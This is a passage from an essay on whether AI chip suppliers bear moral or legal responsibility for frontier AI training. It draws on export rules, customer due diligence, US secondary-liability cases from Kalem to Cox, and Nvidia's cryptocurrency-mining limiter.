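Customers who seem separate may depend on each other because they share the cost of research. Suppose a new chip costs $10 billion to design. Hospitals and other benign customers would pay $8 billion more than their chips cost to make, and a laboratory would pay another $4 billion. The company could not afford to design the chip without the laboratory, so the hospitals' benefits depend on supplying the laboratory and should count in deciding whether to supply it. If the benign customers would pay $12 billion above manufacturing costs, the company could design the chip without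 the laboratory, and the argument fails. It also fails if the company has already recovered the chip's design costs, though losing the laboratory might still affect the next chip.

This argument is hard to combine with the general-purpose defense, because a larger benign market makes it less plausible that the company needs frontier laboratories to pay for its research.

Resale also makes it harder to separate sales to one user from sales to another. A manufacturer that supplies a distributor may not know where the chips will end up. Even without a distributor, the buyer is often not the user. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. When Nvidia sells to a cloud company with thousands of tenants, it may be unable to refuse one tenant without refusing them all. Nvidia could still ask the cloud company who its largest tenants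 are.

Similarly, when the cloud company knows customers only by a credit card, it cannot distinguish a student who rents eight GPUs overnight from anyone else who does, so it has to judge that service as a whole. But a customer that wants thousands of GPUs for months will normally negotiate a contract, which the company can judge separately.

### Two data centers, each with one user

Some suppliers have built or handed over whole data centers for a single laboratory. Amazon's Project Rainier includes a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that by October 2026 the campus had Trainium2 chips equivalent to 818,000 H100s and about a gigawatt of power capacity for its computers, at a capital cost of $39.3 billion. At the end of 2025, when it had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, it already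 supplied roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's computing power, by Epoch AI's estimates.

Amazon can hardly regard Anthropic as an unknown member of the public. Amazon describes Trainium2 as built specifically for training AI systems, unlike the general-purpose chips in a laptop, and quotes the chip's head architect saying that Rainier "will usher in the next generation of artificial intelligence models." SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the Rainier campus will host both training and inference, that Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and that Anthropic has reportedly given technical advice that made Amazon's infrastructure more efficient. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business told CNBC, when Anthropic was using about 500,000 chips there, that Anthropic had "doubled down on that order."

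All this is good evidence that Amazon knows it is supplying frontier training. It doesn't prove that Amazon knows the training is wrong, if it is wrong, since Amazon's executives may sincerely think Anthropic is careful. But they would have to defend that opinion of Anthropic, and pointing to the other customers who rent Trainium chips wouldn't help.

Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent from SpaceX, is a more complicated case. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk's Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*. The press release quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center* lists training, inference and scientific simulation among the jobs the center's 220,000 GPUs can do. That list describes the product and gives little idea of what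 the center does now that it has one tenant.

Knowing that SpaceX leases its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic does not settle what the chips there are used for. Anthropic said the capacity would directly serve paying Claude subscribers (Oladimeji, 2026, *Anthropic to Tap Entire Colossus 1 AI Compute Cluster*). Tom's Hardware reports in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* that the center's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training SpaceX's own model, Grok, and that Anthropic was using it for inference. "Unsuitable" may be too strong, since Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was willing to lease the center because training had already moved to Colossus 2. Although Anthropic is a frontier laboratory, it is probably not using every chip at Colossus 1 to train frontier models. Still, running inference there can free Anthropic's other chips for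 training, so SpaceX cannot treat the lease as unconnected with training.

The lease also shows that a chip's user can change long after the sale. The GPUs in Colossus 1 were serving SpaceX's AI business before Anthropic began using them. Even if Nvidia had investigated the original buyer perfectly, it would have learned nothing about the current user.

### What US export rules test

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export rules, judges both products and customers. Its January rule for sales to China and Macau covers the Nvidia H200 and less advanced chips (Federal Register, 2026). A chip qualifies only if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

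If a chip passes these tests, officials consider the license application case by case instead of presuming they will deny it. The seller must also list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, have an independent laboratory test samples of the chips, and certify that the buyer will screen out prohibited users. Checks on a buyer's identity and business are called know-your-customer checks, after the ones banks make on account holders.

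Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. It requires exporters to get a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Exporters and data centers must also perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking who owns them.

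Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling. Colossus 1 has nearly 400 times that many GPUs. The two rules use tests of several kinds:

| What officials judge | Test |
|---|---|
| The chip | TPP below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |
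| Total sales of the chip | Shipments to China and Macau at most half of shipments to US customers |
| The destination | License needed for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high |
| The customer | Location of its headquarters or its ultimate parent's |
| The amount of computing | More than 12 million TPP for customers based in embargoed countries or Macau |
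| The use | License requirement for remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems |

The exemption for recommender systems covers one benign use rather than a customer's whole business. The bureau exempts these systems because, in its judgment, they do not pose the same threat to national security, which is a narrower claim than saying they are harmless.

The new rule also covers split orders and later changes of use. It counts data centers that operate as a unit as one, and it may require a license if a data center starts serving restricted customers after receiving the chips. An earlier regulation, which the government never enforced and has now rescinded, dealt with split orders through an annual limit. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes an exception that let exporters send each customer up to 26.9 million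 TPP a year, in any number of shipments.

These rules address foreign threats, so they give Amazon no guidance on whether to supply Anthropic in Indiana. Even the license requirement for the five countries exempts companies with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Department also proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs by those customers. Extending such checks to American laboratories would go further. But the rules show that a government can write a test based on the customer, the amount of computing and the use, without treating every GPU owner as a suspect.

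### The case against checking customers

Customer checks threaten privacy. A drug company may not want its cloud provider to know which disease it is working on. For the largest contracts, such as one for 220,000 GPUs, the supplier usually knows the customer's name and general purpose already. A high threshold would also spare the student with eight GPUs from checks. Privacy is harder to protect when the decision to sell depends on what the customer runs. A data center that relies on the exemption for recommender systems has to either believe the customer or inspect its work in some way. Asking a large customer who it is and what it plans to do is therefore much easier to defend than monitoring its computations.

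Another objection is that investigating each customer costs too much. By the January rule's estimate, a license application takes 29.7 minutes, which is too short to include a serious investigation of the buyer. But even if investigating Anthropic properly cost SpaceX $5 million, the lease, at $1.25 billion a month, would bring in that much in about three hours. The same investigation would bankrupt a small reseller, so it makes sense to demand more from the sellers of large clusters.

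Banking offers one way to reduce the burden. Banks must find out who owns the companies that open accounts with them. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency proposed making permanent an exemption from repeating this check every time an existing customer opens another account. A chip company could similarly investigate a laboratory once and update its findings when something important changed, such as the laboratory's owner or plans.

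Discrimination is a more serious worry, because the export rules depend heavily on nationality. A Chinese hospital group that reads scans on rented computers could, if it rented enough computing power, fall under the same license requirement as a Chinese AI laboratory, although officials could then treat the two differently. A university in Indonesia needs a license for chips that an American-owned company next door can receive without one. Once companies have to collect information, governments can also require them to ask for more. The Treasury's proposal includes a change concerning the immigration status of companies' owners, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

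A seller worried about reckless training can ask every customer, American or foreign, how large the planned model is, how the laboratory will test it and who can stop the work. It doesn't need to ask about nationality. The export rules depend on nationality because they are meant to serve a different aim, keeping computing power from rival governments.

Critics of customer checks also ask why private companies should judge which research is too dangerous. Musk gave them a good example when he said that SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies taking the right steps to ensure that AI is good for humanity, and reserved the right to reclaim it "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity." Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX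 also competes with Anthropic, so it could gain by deciding that Anthropic had become dangerous. Amazon could gain by overlooking harm, because it has invested in Anthropic.

This is a strong reason not to let suppliers improvise. They could publish their standards in advance, put them in contracts and have someone without a stake in the customer assess the evidence. Governments can take over part of the job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a scheme for approving data centers abroad as trusted users of advanced chips. But a supplier that makes no judgment still supplies the computing power. When the evidence against a customer is clear, a supplier that refuses to sell no more usurps the role of the courts than a shopkeeper who refuses a knife to a man who has announced a murder. When experts disagree about the danger, as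 they do about frontier training, a public standard would be much better than each executive's private opinion.

Finally, customer checks fail if the named buyer passes the chips to someone else. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, on suspicion of sending Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says it takes its duty to comply with export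 law "extremely seriously."

Huang had resigned on November 12 over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia then set up an export control committee to oversee its trade compliance staff (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). On November 23, the board reinstated Huang and said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*). Whatever investigators conclude about Megaspeed, the people who check a customer should not have to answer to someone with a personal tie to that customer.

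Diversion makes customer checks less reliable, but a seller can ask whether the buyer has a building and enough electricity for the chips, and can inspect the chips after delivery. A $12 billion order clearly justifies a visit. Some smugglers will get past any check, but Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide. The largest American laboratories mostly rent computing capacity under their own names, and Epoch AI can track the growth of the campus in New Carlisle from satellite images and public filings.

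## When does the law hold sellers liable for what buyers do?

For more than a century, American courts have had to decide whether a seller's liability should depend on the product or on the buyer, in cases about films, video recorders, sugar and morphine. The best-known test for secondary liability (legal responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits) comes from copyright law and closely resembles the general-purpose defense. Under this test, a company may sell a product that some buyers use to infringe copyright, as long as the product has substantial non-infringing uses.

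In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a company had filmed the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film to dealers, who arranged public showings. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held the company liable because it had made the film especially for such showings and advertised it for them. But he thought ordinary goods were different, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. In Holmes's example, a liquor seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" that the buyer plans to break the law does not make the seller responsible. Catholic theologians also used the example of a whiskey seller, but they asked in addition whether he had a good enough reason for the sale.

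### The Betamax

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some owners were taping their programs. The studios wanted damages and an order to stop Sony selling the machine. Surveys by both sides found that most owners mainly recorded programs to watch once at a more convenient time, which the courts called time-shifting. In January 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. According to Ochoa, the justices had first voted five to four against Sony, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor changed her mind.

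Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed patent law's rule on "staple articles," which are ordinary goods with a substantial use that does not infringe the patent. Patent owners can't stop people from selling staple articles, because that would let them control goods that others need for unrelated work. Stevens held that selling copying equipment is likewise lawful if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

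He found two such uses. Some broadcasters, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, did not mind if people taped their programs. Stevens also held that, even when the broadcaster objected, time-shifting was fair use, which copyright law allows.

Another of Stevens's reasons was that Sony's only contact with Betamax users came at the moment of sale. A company that sells gaming cards through shops is in much the same position, but one that invests in a laboratory and sends engineers there has contact with the buyer beyond the sale.

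The other reason was that the studios owned well under 10% of television programming, but a victory would have given them a say in whether anybody could buy a recorder. Stevens wrote that copyright owners could not win such a case unless the remedy affected only their own programs or they spoke for virtually all copyright owners. He was protecting innocent users from losing the product. If a chip company can refuse one laboratory and keep supplying hospitals, the hospitals don't need that protection. Their benefits canceled out of the expected-value comparison for the same reason.

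### How small a lawful share is enough?

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. The lower courts still ruled for the companies, because people could also use the software lawfully, for example to share the works of Shakespeare. In June 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. It adopted the inducement rule, under which someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever the device's lawful uses.

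The evidence of inducement was strong. Both companies had courted users of Napster, a file-sharing service that the music industry was suing. StreamCast's chief technology officer had said the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued." Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people copied more. Justice David Souter, who wrote the opinion, added that profiting from heavy use would not by itself have proved bad intent.

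Souter did not decide whether a lawful share of about 10% counts as substantial. Six other justices split evenly on the question in separate opinions. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two colleagues, thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal. She added that even a large number of lawful files would not make the lawful use substantial, because they might still be a small fraction of all the files copied.

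In his concurrence in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), Justice Stephen Breyer replied that the Betamax had done no better, since only about 9% of the recordings people made on it were of programs whose owners had agreed to taping. He also gave weight to the word "capable," which he took to cover uses likely to develop later, and conceded that a 10% share of lawful uses might not be enough if it would never grow. Breyer would protect the seller of any product unless people will use it "almost exclusively" to infringe copyright or the seller encourages them to. He feared that otherwise an inventor in a garage or a dorm room would have to guess how a court would later weigh the product's uses, and might owe enormous damages for guessing wrong.

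AI chips would easily pass Breyer's version of the test and very probably Ginsburg's. If frontier research takes about a fifth of AI computing power, other uses take about four fifths, eight times the share that satisfied Breyer. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic one day had 80% of the world's AI computing power, as in Epoch AI's naive illustration, and used all of it for training, the remaining 20% would still be enough for Breyer.

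We learn very little about how much harm a product's other uses do when it passes such an easy test. Ginsburg's remark about large totals is also a good answer to Huang's point about a billion GPU owners.

### Cox and the customers it knew about

Sony could not tell which Betamax owners were infringing, but an internet provider can trace a download to a subscriber's account. A company working for Sony and other record labels sent Cox Communications, which had about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices of infringement over about two years, according to the National Law Review. Cox responded with a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings. In that time, Ochoa writes, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The labels sued in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

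The jury had found Cox liable on two grounds, but an appeals court upheld only one. The court rejected vicarious liability, which applies when someone profits directly from an infringement that he has the right and ability to stop, because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and earned the same whether or not subscribers pirated music. It upheld contributory infringement because Cox, to keep collecting fees, had continued to serve particular subscribers whom it expected to go on infringing.

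On March 25, 2026, all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

- Inducement: the provider actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster did.
- Tailoring: the provider offered a service that has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

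Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged infringement, however feebly, and people use the internet for many other things. Thomas rejected the appeals court's view that a company is liable if it supplies someone it knows will infringe. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that the decision will also make it harder to sue AI companies over infringement by their users.

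The decision strongly favors suppliers. If courts applied the same rule to chips, a company could know that a particular customer was breaking the law, keep selling to that customer for profit, and still escape liability, as long as the company never encouraged the offense and the chips had other uses.

Legal scholars have criticized Thomas's reasoning. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, write that it "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent,'" though they warn other critics not to let details distract them from the larger issue. Ochoa complains that Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had nothing more to do with a customer after the sale, while Cox went on serving its subscribers every month and had to decide what to do when it learned that some were infringing copyright. A cloud company that rents out chips has to make the same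 kind of decision when it learns that a customer is misusing them.

### Sotomayor's separate opinion

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas had limited liability too much. She would have kept a third route to liability, aiding and abetting, which means helping someone commit a wrong with the intention that he succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intention from what the helper knew. The law may treat a person as intending a result if he acts knowing that it is substantially certain to follow.

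Cox did not know enough for that, because a notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it. In a family home, the infringer might be a teenager or a neighbor who had the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served student housing, hospitals, military bases, and smaller internet companies with thousands of customers of their own.

Sotomayor excused Cox because it did not know which person on a shared internet connection was infringing copyright. That reason would not help a company that equips a data center for one laboratory, as in New Carlisle, where the user is known to be Anthropic. It would still protect a cloud company that rents eight GPUs to a university without knowing which student is using them.

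Sotomayor relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had treated the group much as they treated their other users, and had given no particular help with the attack. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that she also relied on the case in which Mexico sued Smith & Wesson and other gun companies for supplying its drug cartels. That suit also failed, in 2025.

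*Taamneh* is a useful precedent for a seller of gaming cards, who treats criminals like any other customer because he can't tell them apart. It is less useful to a supplier that assigns its own engineers to one laboratory and builds a campus for it, because not every customer gets that treatment.

The Supreme Court has set a stricter rule for sellers in trademark cases than Thomas's rule. In 1982, it held that a manufacturer is responsible if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa points out that this is nearly the same standard the Court rejected in *Cox*. The test applies to each customer, so a seller cannot satisfy it by pointing to the product's other uses. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to argue that *Cox* has undermined the trademark rule.

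### Sugar and morphine

Criminal courts have faced the same problem, with higher stakes for the seller. In the 1930s, prosecutors charged 68 people over 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York. Five were dealers who had sold sugar, yeast or cans that ended up with the distillers. One, a wholesale grocer, had refused a distiller credit because, he said, the man's business was too risky.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), Justice Harlan Stone upheld a lower court's decision to clear five dealers who had sold ordinary goods to illegal distillers. His reason was narrow and did not give sellers a general license to supply known criminals. Prosecutors had charged the dealers with joining a conspiracy among the distillers, but someone can know that a customer runs a still without knowing that he is conspiring with other people. Nobody had charged the dealers with aiding the distilling itself,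 so Stone did not decide whether they were guilty of that.

Three years later a drug wholesaler tried to rely on *Falcone*. Direct Sales, a mail-order company in Buffalo, had supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 tablets of twice that strength, about 180 times the morphine an average doctor would have used. He was selling it to addicts and dealers.

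Justice Wiley Rutledge, writing for the Court in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), upheld Direct Sales's conviction for conspiring with Tate. He wrote that the company had misread *Falcone*. Anything can be used illegally, he explained, but some goods, such as machine guns, are much more prone to it than others, such as hunting rifles. A large order or a sudden increase in purchases can therefore prove that a seller of morphine knew what the buyer was doing, even though the same facts may be innocent when the product is sugar.

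The seller also had to intend to further the crime, not just know about it. Rutledge inferred that intent from how Direct Sales did business. The company had offered bulk discounts, urged Tate to buy more and kept up the trade for years. It also had a "stake in the venture" because it knew that profits on this scale could come only from illegal sales.

Narcotics made up about 15% of Direct Sales' revenue and 2.5% of its sales by volume. Most of what the company sold was therefore harmless, and plenty of its morphine presumably went to patients in pain, but that did not excuse its sales to Tate.

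Within the United States, AI chips are closer to sugar than to morphine, because anyone may buy them. The government does restrict exports, but because of who the foreign buyers are. Rutledge's remark about machine guns, however, suggests that the largest orders are closer to morphine. He reasoned that gangsters were the normal private buyers of machine guns, so a seller should have known what the guns were for. A seller can likewise infer from an order for 300,000 accelerators that the buyer is a large AI or cloud company, though not that it will train a model.

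### Chips in Russian missiles

Chipmakers have been sued over what other people did with their products. On December 10, 2025, lawyers for dozens of Ukrainian civilians filed five suits in Texas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of "willful ignorance" as their chips passed through other distributors into Russian missiles and Iranian-made drones.

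The plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, so they did not need to allege that anyone at Intel wanted Russia to bomb them. In the passages that The Texas Lawbook quotes, they say that government agencies, investigators and journalists had given the companies "extensive notice" of the diversion, and that the companies failed to take reasonable measures against it, "in breach of their duties of care." This claim resembles Uniacke's view that people are responsible for foreseeable harm that they give others the means to do.

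Negligence fits the critics' complaint about frontier AI better than any test based on intention, because the critics mostly accuse laboratories and their suppliers of carelessness. The general-purpose defense is also weaker against a negligence claim. Very few of these companies' chips can have ended up in missiles, but if a cheap check on distributors would have kept some of them out, the millions of chips in washing machines and cars don't justify skipping that check.

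In a negligence claim, plaintiffs generally have to show that the seller's carelessness caused the harm, which is hard when a part has changed hands several times and Russia might have found a replacement. The chain of sales would be shorter for a chip company that supplies a laboratory directly. But nobody can sue for damages over a catastrophe that has not happened, while the missiles had already killed people.

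Willful ignorance is also a more serious accusation than carelessness. In patent law, where the Supreme Court calls it willful blindness, the defendant must believe there is a high probability of wrongdoing and deliberately avoid confirming it. A chip executive who told his staff not to ask where a suspicious order was going would meet that standard, but one who never thought about it would not.

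### If Congress banned a training run

Apart from negligence, each of these tests requires somebody else to have broken the law. Training a frontier model is not in itself illegal, so a company that sells chips for it is not an accomplice in the legal sense. To see how the tests would treat a chip seller, suppose that Congress banned training runs above a certain size and that a laboratory went ahead with one on 300,000 accelerators. Suppose too that the supplier knew. (Congress might well write a special rule for suppliers into such a law, as it has for patents. The table assumes that it did not, and that courts borrowed the existing tests.)

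| Test | Would the supplier be liable? |
|---|---|
| Substantial lawful use, from *Sony* | No, because the same chips could run finished models or train smaller ones |
| Inducement, from *Grokster* | Yes, if it promoted its chips for the banned runs |
| Inducement or tailoring, from *Cox* | Not merely for knowing about the run |
| Knowing supply, from trademark law | Yes, if it kept supplying chips after it learned of the run |
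| Aiding and abetting, as Sotomayor describes it | Probably, if it was substantially certain that the chips would be used for the run |
| Conspiracy, from *Direct Sales* | Possibly, if it also encouraged the orders or had a stake in the laboratory |
| Negligence, as in the Ukrainian suits | Only if the run harmed someone and reasonable care would have prevented it |

Tailoring would be hard to prove even for chips built for training. Google's TPU 8t can train both weather models and frontier models, and Justice Breyer thought about 10% lawful use was enough to protect a product's seller.

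Inducement is a greater danger to suppliers because it depends on what they say and do. Nvidia and Google can lawfully advertise chips for frontier training today, but after a ban the same advertisements would resemble StreamCast's appeals to Napster users.

Vicarious liability might apply to some cloud companies that the rule in *Cox* would not reach, because Thomas's opinion did not change that doctrine. A cloud company can stop a training run, so the dispute would be over whether it profits directly from the run. SpaceX charges Anthropic a fixed monthly rent for Colossus 1, which is like Cox's flat fee. Amazon has a larger interest in the outcome because its investment in Anthropic becomes more valuable if the next model succeeds.

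Tests based on intention also have a weakness that does not show in this example, because the example bans the training itself. A supplier can be substantially certain that a laboratory will train a model, but nobody is substantially certain that the model will cause a catastrophe. If the law punished only the catastrophe, a supplier could truthfully say that it neither intended nor expected one. Laws against drunk driving avoid this problem by forbidding the dangerous act whether or not it leads to a crash.

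### Should the legal test guide a seller's conscience?

A supplier may deserve blame even if the Supreme Court would not hold it liable for knowingly serving a wrongdoer, because several of the judges' reasons don't apply to a company's own decision about whether to sell. The Court's decisions do carry some moral weight, since judges have thought carefully about sellers for a long time and the staple-article rule protects innocent people's freedom to buy useful things.

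Money can largely repair a copyright owner's loss. The Congressional Research Service gives the usual range of statutory damages as $750 to $30,000 for each work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement is willful. If the justices were wrong about the Betamax, two rich studios lost some royalties, and the studios had admitted at trial that they had not yet suffered any harm. Breyer could therefore accept the risk of waiting to see what lawful uses people found for file sharing. Waiting would be much more dangerous with a technology that could cause human extinction, which damages could not repair.

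How careful a chip seller should be also depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance is as close to zero as Huang says, it hardly matters that nobody could compensate for it. But a rule designed for royalties is a poor guide for someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand.

Judges also fear discouraging lawful trade. A decision against Sony would have worried everyone who made typewriters, tape recorders or photocopiers, because courts would have applied it to them too. A chip company that turns down one laboratory sets no legal precedent and exposes no inventor to ruinous damages. Public blame can also discourage trade if people condemn every seller whose product is misused. Breyer's concern is therefore a reason for critics to specify which sales they object to, but it gives a company little reason to complete a sale that it has good evidence against.

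In the copyright cases, the justices were also deciding how much to leave to Congress. Stevens thought Congress was better able to balance the interests that a new technology affects, and Thomas was reluctant to extend liability beyond the statute. That is sensible for judges, who have to respect the limits of their office. But an executive who declines an order doesn't take any authority from Congress, and it would be odd to say she must supply a customer until Congress tells her to stop.

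Some of the sympathy for Cox came from concern for its subscribers. Ochoa, who disliked Thomas's reasoning, still thought that losing internet access was a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement, and a whole family could lose it because of one teenager. A laboratory that can't get chips for its next model suffers a serious business loss, but it still has its existing models and its customers can keep using them.

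Judges have sometimes said that the law does not punish all bad behavior. In a footnote to *Direct Sales*, Rutledge wrote that a seller could make casual sales with "a considerable degree of carelessness" without becoming a conspirator. He even allowed some latitude for repeated sales to a buyer the seller knew was breaking the law, provided the seller did not encourage him. Rutledge was deciding who should be convicted of a federal crime, and a seller can behave badly without deserving conviction.

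Legal liability can also extend further than blame. Courts have held the owners of entertainment venues vicariously liable when performers there infringed copyright, even when the owners did not know. An owner who had taken every reasonable precaution might still have to pay, though hardly anyone would blame him.

A conscientious seller can learn more from the facts that courts look for than from their verdicts. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned Direct Sales that convicted doctors were using it as a source of supply, and asked it to stop listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets. The company did so, but kept offering lots of 1,000 at attractive discounts. When Tate later ordered 1,100 tablets on one form, the company sent him 1,000, told him to order the other 100 separately, and enclosed a sticker in red print urging him to stock up. A chip company that received credible evidence against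 a laboratory and responded by dividing the laboratory's order into smaller shipments would deserve blame for much the same reason, whether or not a court could convict it.

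## Can chipmakers block one use and allow the rest?

In the Grokster case, the court held it against the two software companies that they had never tried to filter out copyrighted files. A critic could similarly ask why chipmakers don't build a chip that runs games, simulations and finished AI models but can't train a frontier model. A shop could sell such chips to strangers without wondering what they would do with them. Nvidia once tried a similar restriction on cryptocurrency mining.

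### The hash-rate limiter

The cryptocurrency Ethereum used to rely on miners to confirm transactions. A miner's computer put one guess after another through a fixed calculation called a hash, and the first miner to get a result below a set target earned new coins. Graphics cards were good at this calculation. In early 2021 a miner could earn about $15 a day with one RTX 3090, then Nvidia's best gaming card. Professional miners were buying cards by the pallet (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*), and gamers found them sold out.

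On February 18, 2021, Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect features of Ethereum's calculation and slow the card down. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, wrote on Nvidia's blog that the company wanted its gaming cards to go to gamers. He did not object to mining itself, and the same post introduced a separate line of mining processors, called CMP, which had no display outputs and so were useless to gamers. The fastest could make 86 million guesses a second (86 MH/s) on 320 watts, which was worse than the RTX 3080 gaming card's 98 MH/s on 224 watts.

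Nvidia also had commercial reasons for making the CMP, which miners couldn't resell to gamers. When an earlier mining boom ended, miners sold their used cards, which competed with new ones.

An Nvidia spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the RTX 3060's limit on cryptocurrency mining, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 mining limiter has an embarrassingly easy workaround*. In March Nvidia accidentally removed the limit in some configurations when it gave developers a test driver. A card with that driver could mine at its full speed of about 50 MH/s. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* notes that the workaround did not suit large mining rigs.

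In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These required a recent driver, so owners could not install an older one that lacked the limit, as Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle*. Cards already sold kept their full speed, and the new ones were labeled "Lite Hash Rate" on the box. In the quarter that ended on August 1, the limited cards made up more than 80% of shipments in Nvidia's current gaming series, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. The mining processors brought in $266 million, less than the $400 million Nvidia had forecast, and TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* reports that the company expected little from them afterwards.

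By then miners had software that restored about 70% of a limited card's full speed. Others got full use of their cards by mining two currencies at once. On May 7, 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that it could remove the limit entirely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). In one test, an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 megahashes per second, compared with 85 to 88 before, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

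On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, which left the limiter without its purpose. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver that removed the limit but didn't mention the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). When PC Gamer tested the driver for *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), an RTX 3080 Ti's mining speed on a related currency rose from 75 to 103 MH/s.

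### What Nvidia proved

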